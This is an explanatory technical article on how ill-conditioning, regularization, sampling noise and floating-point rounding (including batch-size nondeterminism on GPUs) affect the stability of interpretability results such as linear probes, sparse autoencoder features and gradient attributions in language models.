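# Numerical conditioning and the reproducibility of interpretability results

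## What makes an interpretability result sensitive to small changes?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A large language model has billions of parameters, and reading them one by one explains very little, so researchers use methods that reduce the model's inner workings to something a person can inspect, such as a direction, a set of scores or a short list of components. Many of these methods fit or rank something, and the result can change a good deal when the researcher slightly changes the data, a random choice or a setting. Anyone who relies on the explanation, for instance in a safety audit, needs to know how much it can change and why.

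Interpretability research usually starts with the activation, the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. For example, *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) trained probes to predict a person's year of birth from the activation at the end of the person's name. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often conclude that the network represents the property along that direction.

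An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one internal component, contributed to an output. It measures a change from a reference called the baseline, such as a black image or the activation that the network computes for an altered prompt.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and its activation, is a feature. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as candidates that must still pass tests such as interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal activation and observes the effect on the output. Interventions are also the direct way to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Intervening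 on every candidate connection takes more computation as the network grows, so researchers often use gradient-based approximations instead, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

### The condition number

The condition number is the largest factor by which a calculation can magnify a small relative error in its input. With a condition number of 10, a 1% error in the input can cause an error of up to 10% in the output. A calculation with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned.

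The most common case in interpretability is the linear system Aw = b. When a researcher fits a linear probe by least squares, A is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together, with each entry's variance on the diagonal. The vector b holds each entry's covariance with the property the researcher wants to predict, and w holds the probe's weights. Solving for w means multiplying b by the inverse of A. Other probes use the same inverse explicitly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a common method that multiplies the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples by the inverse covariance matrix.

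The inverse of a covariance matrix shrinks or enlarges an error depending on the error's direction. A covariance matrix has perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which it multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the data in that direction. The inverse divides by the eigenvalue, so it shrinks anything that lies along a direction where the data vary a lot. If the data hardly vary along a direction and the eigenvalue is, say, 0.001, the inverse enlarges both the signal and the error in that direction a thousandfold.

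Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, derive the resulting bound in two steps. Suppose that b carries a small error δb. The error in the weights is then the inverse of A times δb, and its length is at most the length of δb divided by the smallest eigenvalue, λmin. The vector b, for its part, equals Aw, so its length is at most the largest eigenvalue, λmax, times the length of w. Together these give

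‖δw‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ (λmax / λmin) × ‖δb‖ / ‖b‖

For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Nearly the same inequality holds for errors in A itself.

Many errors are far smaller than the bound, which also depends on the variables' units. For example, the covariance matrix of two uncorrelated variables with variances of 1 and 0.0001 has a condition number of 10,000, but rescaling the second variable removes the problem. Small eigenvalues are more troublesome when they come from variables that nearly duplicate one another, because rescaling does not help.

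### Two variables that nearly duplicate each other

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of strongly correlated variables to explain why fitted weights often take large values of opposite sign. Suppose two entries of an activation, x₁ and x₂, each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.999. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalue 1.999 along (1, 1), the direction in which both entries rise together, and eigenvalue 0.001 along (1, −1), the difference between them. The condition number is the ratio of these eigenvalues, about 2,000. Real activations can have similar condition numbers. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6, a ratio of roughly 2,400.

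Suppose first that both entries have a covariance of exactly 1 with the target. The vector (1, 1) is parallel to the first eigenvector, so applying the inverse divides it by 1.999, which gives weights of about (0.5, 0.5). A researcher would conclude that the two entries matter equally.

Now suppose the measured covariances are (1.001, 0.999) instead. (Covariances, unlike correlations, can exceed 1.) This vector is the sum of (1, 1) and (0.001, −0.001). The first part gives (0.5, 0.5) as before. The second lies along the difference direction, and dividing it by 0.001 gives (1, −1). The weights are now about (1.5, −0.5), and the same researcher would conclude that the first entry dominates and the second counts against the property.

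The input changed by 0.1% and the weights by about 200%, so this error is amplified by the full condition number. The weights also change direction by about 63 degrees. An error of the same size along the other eigenvector, which gives covariances of (1.001, 1.001), changes the weights by 0.1% and leaves their direction the same. The weights are just as sensitive to errors in the matrix as to errors in the vector. If the researcher estimates the covariance between the two entries as 0.998 and keeps (1.001, 0.999) for the target, the small eigenvalue doubles and the weights become about (1, 0), which supports another interpretation, that the second entry is irrelevant.

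### Why accurate predictions can hide the problem

The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) give almost the same predictions, even though the weight on x₂ changes sign. The predictions differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a standard deviation of about 0.045, compared with about 1 for the predictions themselves. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (Finocchio and Krivobokova, 2026) shows more generally that, for two features with correlation ρ, replacing the weights β₁ and β₂ with their average increases the mean squared error by (1 − ρ)(β₁ − β₂)²/2, which is 0.002 here.

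With more variables, the same thing happens along every direction of low variance. When the weights move away from the best fit, the squared error rises in proportion to the eigenvalue of the direction in which they move. Sharma and colleagues call the directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", by analogy with physical systems that deform with little energy. A small eigenvalue enlarges errors in the weights and also shrinks the effect of those errors on the predictions. Test accuracy is therefore a poor check on the weights along these directions, where the explanation is most prone to error.

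The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The two weight vectors in the example have a cosine similarity of about 0.45.

Actual probes cover a wide range on this scale:

- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared ten toxicity probes, each fitted to a different set of 500 comments, and found an average cosine of 0.25 between them. That is low, though well above chance, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.
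- In a study of small networks that solve mazes, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found several probes with accuracies between 78% and 85% whose directions did not recur from one seed to the next. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run.)
- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refitted each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the questions each time. The two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in one language model and 0.84 in another. For the plain difference between the class averages, a calculation that involves no inverse, the figure was 0.99.

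Probes can remain stable when the model changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes with a strong penalty on large weights, and they kept a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe even after the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model into 30 different personas.

A low cosine can also overstate the disagreement, because the cosine weights all directions equally, including those in which the data hardly vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked with activations of 8,192 entries whose variance was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. When they weighted each direction by the covariance of the data, the cosine predicted how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In the two-variable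 example, the weighted cosine is 0.999.

Which version to use depends on the claim. If the claim is only that two probes score this kind of data alike, the weighted cosine is the better test. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) used it to show that a detector of AI-generated images had a reproducible decision boundary across five refits, although the eight separate axes the researchers had divided it into were not reproducible. Agreement in scores is not enough to show that the network represents something along a particular direction. For example, Emneby and colleagues found probes that predicted very well but whose directions hardly affected the network's output.

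### What regularization buys and what it costs

Regularization limits extreme solutions by adding a term to a fit or an inverse. The most common form in regression is ridge, which adds a constant to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix and raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. Adding 0.1 in the example gives eigenvalues of 2.099 and 0.101, and the condition number falls from about 2,000 to 21. The perturbed covariances (1.001, 0.999) now yield weights of about (0.49, 0.47), roughly one degree from equal weights.

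Ridge introduces bias, an error that more data will not remove. Part of this bias is harmless shrinkage. For the unperturbed covariances, ridge gives about (0.48, 0.48) instead of (0.5, 0.5), which scales the predictions down by nearly 5%, about as much as they changed when the weights shifted. The bias is more serious if the small difference between the covariances was real and (1.5, −0.5) was the true answer, because ridge would still return (0.49, 0.47). It multiplies the solution along each eigenvector by λ/(λ + α), where λ is the eigenvalue and α the added constant, so here it keeps 95% of the sum and 1% of the difference, whether that difference is noise or signal. Regularization therefore helps only if the directions of low variance contain little that matters, which may not hold in language models. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) examined 17 language models and found that concepts tend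 to lie away from the directions of largest variance.

Ridge also raises every variance and weakens every correlation, as Tabeart, Dance and colleagues (2019) prove in *Improving the condition number of estimated covariance matrices*, a study aimed at weather forecasting. In the example, the correlation drops from 0.999 to about 0.91. The paper also compares ridge with a method that raises only the eigenvalues below a threshold. For the same final condition number, this method increases the variances less than ridge does.

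Not every penalty makes a fit stable. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights to set most of them to zero, tends to keep one arbitrarily chosen variable from a correlated group and drop the others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that lists of "responsible" neurons from such a fit need not be unique.

### Four causes of variation

A result may change on repetition for at least four reasons, and they need different remedies.

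Ill-conditioning, the magnification described above, is a property of the calculation and produces no error by itself. The error it magnifies is most often sampling noise, which arises because a finite dataset never gives exactly the covariances of the population it comes from. Sharma and colleagues give a formula that separates ill-conditioning from sampling noise. For given inputs, the variance of a variable's least-squares weight is the unexplained variance of the target, divided by the number of examples, times a factor 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that variable's variance that the other variables can predict. In the two-variable example this factor is about 500. With 500 examples and an unexplained variance of 1, each weight has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the swing from 0.5 to 1.5. If the two variables were unrelated, the standard deviation would be 0.045. With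 the original variables, collecting 50,000 examples would reduce it to 0.1 without changing the condition number.

An explanation is non-identifiable when even unlimited data would not determine it, because several different explanations satisfy the same criteria. In the example, a correlation of 0.999 makes the problem ill-conditioned, but there is still one best pair of weights, which can be found with enough data. At a correlation of exactly 1, the two variables are the same variable, so any two weights with the right sum predict equally well and no dataset can distinguish them. It is hard to tell from a single unstable result whether the problem is ill-conditioned or non-identifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) argues that instability in circuits is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since noise or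 approximation error could also cause it.

The last cause of sensitivity is a setting that changes the question the experiment answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. It is also relative to the form of the intervention. Méloux and colleagues obtained different circuits when they corrupted the input with more noise, and they note that the components that respond to a large disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a small one. Different circuits found at different noise levels can therefore both be correct.

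Only some of the choices in an interpretability study therefore involve conditioning in the strict sense.

| What the researcher changes | What causes the result to vary |
|---|---|
| The data that enter a matrix inverse | Sampling noise, which ill-conditioning magnifies |
| The seed | Sampling noise if the seed selects the examples; several solutions of similar quality if it sets the starting point of training |
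| The strength of regularization | Partly a change in conditioning, partly a change of question, since each strength defines a different best answer |
| The baseline | A change of question, with sampling noise on top if the researcher draws baselines at random |

The effect of a random seed is the easiest to misread because it depends on the method. A ridge regression has only one solution, so a seed can affect it only through the choice of data or through a numerical solver that stops early. SAE training can end at many different solutions, and SAEs that differ only in their seed learn partly different features, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines. Researchers sometimes confuse the two cases. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* attributes the differences between its ten probes partly to convergence on "different local minima". But those probes were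 logistic regressions, whose loss has no separate local minima, so the differences seem much more likely to come from sampling noise that the fit magnified.

### Measuring how much a result varies

Cosine similarity suits results that are directions. Results that are sets, such as the connections in a circuit, are usually compared with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 score only 15/25, or 0.6, although each contains three quarters of the other. The index also counts every connection equally, so a few unimportant ones close to the cut-off can lower the score.

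Both measures need repeated results to compare, and the bootstrap is an easy way to produce them. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Running the whole analysis on many such datasets shows how much the outcome depends on the particular examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did this for probes with 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples. With so few examples per parameter, a probe may be accurate even though its direction is mostly noise. The study resampled the 32 pairs of examples 200 times, refitted the probe each time, and called a direction stable if the refits' average cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.8.

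Such thresholds depend on which directions are compared and how much training data they share. If two refits each have a cosine of 0.8 with the original direction and their random parts are unrelated, their cosine with each other is only about 0.64. Two probes from five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their training examples, so a cosine of 0.82 between them is weaker evidence of stability than the same cosine between probes trained on separate datasets.

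The bootstrap varies only the data. It captures sampling noise and any magnification the calculation adds, but it keeps the seed, the baseline and the penalty fixed. A narrow spread therefore does not guarantee that the explanation makes sense. Sharma and colleagues fitted 81 variables to the critical temperatures of superconducting materials and repeated the fit on 500 resampled datasets. With 810 materials in each dataset, many weights varied by at least as much as their own average. With twenty times as many materials, the spread was small and the predictions were good on new data, but the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass, which are nearly identical, still received weights of opposite sign.

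## Can rounding error alone change an explanation?

Tests that resample the data or change the seed assume that a model always computes the same activations from the same input. On a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, this is only approximately true. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other prompts the GPU is processing at the time. These errors almost never change how a trained probe classifies a fixed prompt. They matter much more when the model generates text, and they can also affect gradients and newly trained SAEs.

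### Number formats and the order of addition

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give a finer resolution. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) and *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describe the formats in common use:

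| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest relative rounding error | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.000006% | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.05% | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.4% | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

Many models run in bfloat16, which has the same range as float32 and uses half the memory, but is much less precise. The small language model Pythia-70M has output scores near 1,000, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 to 8 apart. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that rounding these scores to bfloat16 destroyed the ranking of the candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised the model's average loss from 4.55 to 6.68.

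Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. In float32 both orders give the same answer here, although some other sums differ in the last bit.

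### Why batch size matters

A GPU usually processes several prompts in a batch. The network's matrix multiplications consist of long sums, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the batch size changes the order in which the terms are added. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for different prompts. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. It may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds the terms in another order.

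On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so the variation in a model's answers looks random to each user. Many people blame the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives identical bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model that always chose the most probable token, and received 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

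Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's predictions at batch sizes of 1 and 32. Out of 32,640 predictions, the most probable token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in float32. The smallest non-zero change in the scores was exactly 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, the ratio expected from bfloat16 having three fewer mantissa bits.

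A test can also miss the problem because of the text length it happens to use. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, a batch size of 16 affected the scores at about 54% of steps when the text was 384 tokens long, but no batch size tested had any effect at 512 tokens. Unlike sampling noise, the error is the same on every run of a given configuration, so averaging those runs will not remove it.

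### A trained probe on perturbed activations

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether such errors matter to a probe trained under one configuration and used under another. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in all three formats at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16, recording activations at four depths for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to recognize positive film reviews or spam messages. Each probe was trained on activations from one format at batch size 4 and tested on the other combinations of format and batch size.

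In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the prompt activations by about 1% of their length in Llama and Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. For Gemma, this was slightly more than converting the whole model from float32 to bfloat16 changed them. The error grew little with depth. In float32, nearly all of the Llama and Qwen prompt activations were identical to the last bit across batch sizes.

The probes were very stable at the prompt. Across 1,392 comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. In float32, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts, either at the prompt or during generation.

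Rounding error changes a two-class probe's classification only when an example lies within rounding distance of the boundary, and few examples do. The model's next token is more sensitive to rounding because the top two of its many thousands of candidates are often almost tied. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed 0.14% of probe classifications at the prompt, compared with 2.1% of next tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found the same sensitivity when they compared bfloat16 with float16. Of 59 diverging answers they traced in one small model, 30 first diverged at an exact tie.

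Once a single token differs, the model continues from a different text. By the 20th generated token, a change of batch size in bfloat16 had led to different tokens for 25% of Khatri's examples, compared with 3.6% in float16 and none in float32. Khatri compared the verdicts on each example between pairs of runs, and separated the examples whose recorded tokens always matched from those whose tokens differed at some point:

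| Where the probe was applied | Verdicts changed, all examples | Matching text | Diverging text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

The "diverging" group contains the same examples in every row. Only a third of them had diverged by the 5th token, which probably explains much of the rise down that column. The 12.9% is weak evidence against the probe, because in most of these cases the probe was scoring two different texts. This distinction may matter little for a monitor, since the same user request can still raise an alarm on one server and not on another.

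These differences build up more over long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32. The choice of software can also change the output. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compared two implementations of attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. They agreed closely in float32, but in bfloat16 they produced different next tokens on 8% of prompts.

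### Why accuracy understates the change

At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, while accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on the same examples. When there are two classes, every changed verdict either corrects a mistake or creates one, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of corrections and the number of new mistakes. If ten verdicts become right and ten others become wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts changed. The changes in Khatri's data were close to balanced, with 6,671 verdicts moving from the first class to the second and 6,813 moving the other way. The change in accuracy understated the share of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at the 20th token.

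An overall score can also hide changes in SAE features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded a model's weights to small integers. This is a common way to save memory, and it disturbs the model much more than a change of batch size does. Duan applied the same SAE before and after rounding, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after had a correlation above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of the active features survived rounding to 8 bits, but only 51% survived rounding to 6. At 7 bits, 19% did not survive, even though the model's score for predicting text improved slightly.

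### Why nearest-neighbour readings are more exposed

Nearest-neighbour methods classify an activation using the stored examples closest to it. Unlike a linear probe, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, they depend on the order of many distances. Some of these distances are almost equal, so a tiny rounding error can swap, for example, the 10th and 11th neighbours.

Khatri found that when the batch size changed in bfloat16, the two sets of ten nearest neighbours at the prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.95. Swapping one neighbour out of ten gives 9/11, or 0.82, so this average would arise if about a quarter of the examples each swapped one. At the 20th generated token the index was below 0.5, mostly because the texts had diverged. Smaller neighbourhoods were less stable than larger ones. Khatri did not test a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a majority vote among ten neighbours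 would often give the same result after one swap. If a method shows an auditor only the most similar example, any change in which example ranks first changes the explanation.

### When activations overflow

Although float16 has a finer resolution than bfloat16, it failed completely on Gemma-3-4B because some of the model's activations exceed 65,504, the largest number float16 can hold. These overflow to infinity, and later steps such as subtracting infinity from infinity produce NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the rest of the calculation. In Khatri's float16 runs of this model, every output score and every recorded activation from the middle of the network onwards was NaN. This happened on all datasets and at all batch sizes, so Khatri excluded these runs from the results.

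The problem is limited range, which bfloat16 avoids because it has as many exponent bits as float32. *XU-RS* (2026) reports a similar case in which an attribution on a Llama model gave invalid values in float16 and ordinary ones in bfloat16. Such failures are at least easy to detect if the software checks for them.

### Refitting the probe and computing gradients

For a trained probe and a fixed input, changing the batch size or numerical format rarely changes the verdict, provided the activations stay within range. This conclusion rests on two fairly easy tasks and small batches, and the verdict-by-verdict comparison covers only probes that Khatri trained in float32 on the final layer.

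Fitting a new probe to the perturbed activations, or inverting their covariance matrix, is a different test because it can magnify errors along directions of low variance. In the previous section's example of two nearly identical variables, with 500 examples and an unexplained variance of 1, suppose that rounding adds an independent error of about 0.01 to each entry, roughly what Khatri measured in bfloat16. Refitting would then change each weight by about 0.3, nearly a third of its standard deviation from sampling noise, but would change the predictions by only about 0.01. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) found clear correlations between rounding errors, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than this estimate, which assumes independence.

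Khatri trained separate probes in each format, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.4 points. But the study did not compare the probes' directions, and a change like the one in the example would barely affect accuracy. Khatri also found that, among the 50 directions in which the activations vary most, rounding errors tended to be larger where the variance was larger. If that pattern continued into the low-variance directions, which Khatri did not examine, it would limit the damage from an inverse.

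*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) comes closest to a refitting test. It retrained SAEs on a toy network with 22 known directions to recover. With the same code, seeds and library version, a poor SAE recovered 18 directions on Linux and 19 on Windows, because the two builds of the library round differently. The count for a good SAE did not change. In an earlier version of the code, which added numbers in a different order, a poor SAE recovered only about a tenth of the directions. Bal attributes the difference between versions to the arithmetic, but it is much larger than the variation between seeds, so something else may have changed too.

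Rounding error can also change gradients, which many attribution methods use and which are computed backwards through the network. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) compared the gradients for fine-tuning Gemma-4 in bfloat16 and float32. On long prompts, the two agreed in the upper third of the network, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but were almost perpendicular in the lower third. On prompts with images, Lee traced the problem to three middle layers of the 12-billion-parameter version, where the backward calculation is ill-conditioned. Errors of one part in 10,000 in the activations pushed the cosine below 0.9 in 7 of 10 tests, and bfloat16 errors are 30 to 130 times larger. Lee studied training, but the gradients with respect to the activations, which attribution methods use, also diverged.

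The problem may be less common on other models and inputs. A Qwen model in Lee's study was much less affected. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) found that a quantity calculated from gradients usually agreed between the two formats, with errors of more than tenfold on under 1% of texts. In four of the worst cases, running the lower half of the backward calculation in float32 removed most of the error. However, higher precision may not make a gradient informative. When Lee took a very small step along the float32 gradient, the loss on three of five prompts fell by less than a fifth of the predicted amount or rose.

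## Why does a probe's direction depend on its regularization?

The penalty used to train a probe affects its direction much more than rounding error does, although the probe's accuracy may barely change. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations in language models, using penalties that differed by a factor of up to 10,000. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, varied by at most 0.8%. Weights on low-variance directions can change a great deal without affecting the predictions, so the stable AUROC is not enough to support the paper's interpretation that the direction is a robust feature of the model. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B described below, adding a ridge penalty turned a probe's direction by at least 58 degrees.

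### The weight on each direction

Emneby and colleagues explain the effect of ridge one direction at a time. They use the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, also called principal directions, as axes, because the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Suppose there are n examples, and the researcher has subtracted the averages from the activations and the target. Let z be an example's coordinate along one principal direction, f its target value and w the probe's weight on that direction. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue.) Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, all the terms that multiply two different weights cancel, and each weight can be found separately by minimizing

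Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf. Dividing by n turns Σz² into the variance along the direction, σ_v², and Σzf into the covariance with the target:

w = covariance / (σ_v² + λ/n)

The term λ/n is the constant that ridge adds to every eigenvalue. Without it, the weight is simply the covariance divided by the variance.

If a direction is unrelated to the target, its sample covariance with the target is only sampling noise. If the target has standard deviation σ_f, each product zf has mean zero and a standard deviation of about σ_v σ_f, so the average of n products is typically about σ_v σ_f/√n. Dividing this by σ_v² gives an unregularized weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The table gives typical values for 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1.

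| Standard deviation along the direction | Chance covariance | Weight without ridge | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |
| 0.001 | 0.000011 | 11 | 0.000009 |

All of these weights are noise. Without ridge, the weight in the last row is 10,000 times as large as the weight in the first, so a few directions of very low variance can determine where the whole probe points. But each of the four directions contributes only about 0.011 to the predictions.

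With λ = 10,000, the constant λ/n is 1.25. Ridge then has little effect on directions whose variance is far above 1.25 and shrinks the weights on those far below it almost to zero. If the penalty grows much further, the variance no longer matters in any direction and the weights become proportional to the covariances. A high-variance direction that is unrelated to the target therefore still gets a weight close to zero under strong ridge.

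### Does the network use the direction?

To find out which penalty gives a direction that the network uses, Emneby and colleagues compared the directions that an unregularized probe, a ridge probe, and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) gave for the same property. DAS uses gradient descent to look for the direction along which interventions have the intended effect.

In Llama-2-7B, the property was the birth year of 8,000 people born in the 20th century. The researchers took the model's activation for one person's name and replaced its component along the chosen direction with the component from a second person's activation. The model then completed a sentence stating that the first person was born in "19…". If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the predicted decade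 and the second person's decade, measured in decades.

The other network was a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, so the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. The researchers fitted probes for these probabilities on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise.

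| Network | Method | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No ridge | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |
| Small transformer | No ridge | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
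| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

(In the small transformer each method gives a plane, and the angle is the larger of the two angles between planes.)

In both networks, the unregularized probe had the lowest prediction loss, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge roughly halved this loss, but even DAS left a loss of 6.4, so no single direction gave full control over the predicted decade.

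Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, so the ridge probe's good score on that measure is less surprising. The angle between the probe and DAS directions is better evidence. The ridge probes were trained only to predict, yet one came within 27 degrees of the DAS direction, which was trained only on interventions. Two random directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. In Llama, the probe's direction moved closer to the DAS direction as the penalty grew, then moved away once the penalty became too large.

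The test may favour directions of high variance, because swapping a component that barely differs between people barely changes the activation. The researchers swapped naturally occurring values because larger, artificial changes can trigger behaviour that never arises on ordinary inputs. The result therefore concerns what the network uses in normal operation, and a much larger push along the unregularized direction might still have an effect. But high variance was not enough by itself, since the ridge probe put little weight on the direction of highest variance in Llama, which had a variance of 25,570. The researchers also restricted DAS to the 100 principal directions on which the unregularized Llama probe put most weight, and found no combination of them that changed the output.

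In the small transformer, 91.5% of the unregularized probe's squared weight lay along a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. That is a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹, small enough that float32 rounding could produce it, so the direction may contain only rounding error.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the penalty

Researchers usually choose a penalty by testing the probe on new data. In Llama, this test shows that the unregularized probe overfits. When Emneby and colleagues trained it on 80% of the examples, its loss was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss only rose from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the same test leads to the wrong choice. The unregularized probe had a loss of 0.00043 on held-out sequences, about eleven times lower than the ridge probe's 0.0049, but steering with it still did almost nothing.

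Even in Llama, the unregularized probe fit some real signal as well as noise. Suppose the best possible linear probe leaves a variance of s² unexplained. Fitting d weights to n examples then gives a loss of about s²(1 − d/n) on the training data and, if the data are roughly Gaussian, about s²/(1 − d/n) on new data. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples, an s² of 0.14 gives roughly the observed losses of 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on new data. It also gives roughly the training loss of 0.067 observed when the probe was trained on all 8,000 examples. With unlimited data, an unregularized probe would therefore probably reach a loss of about 0.14, half that of the ridge probe.

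If this estimate is right, ridge discards real information about birth years along with the noise. The information must be spread thinly, since Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had covariances within three standard errors of zero. Thousands of correlations too small to detect individually can still add up to a good prediction, but the model does not seem to use them when it completes the sentence.

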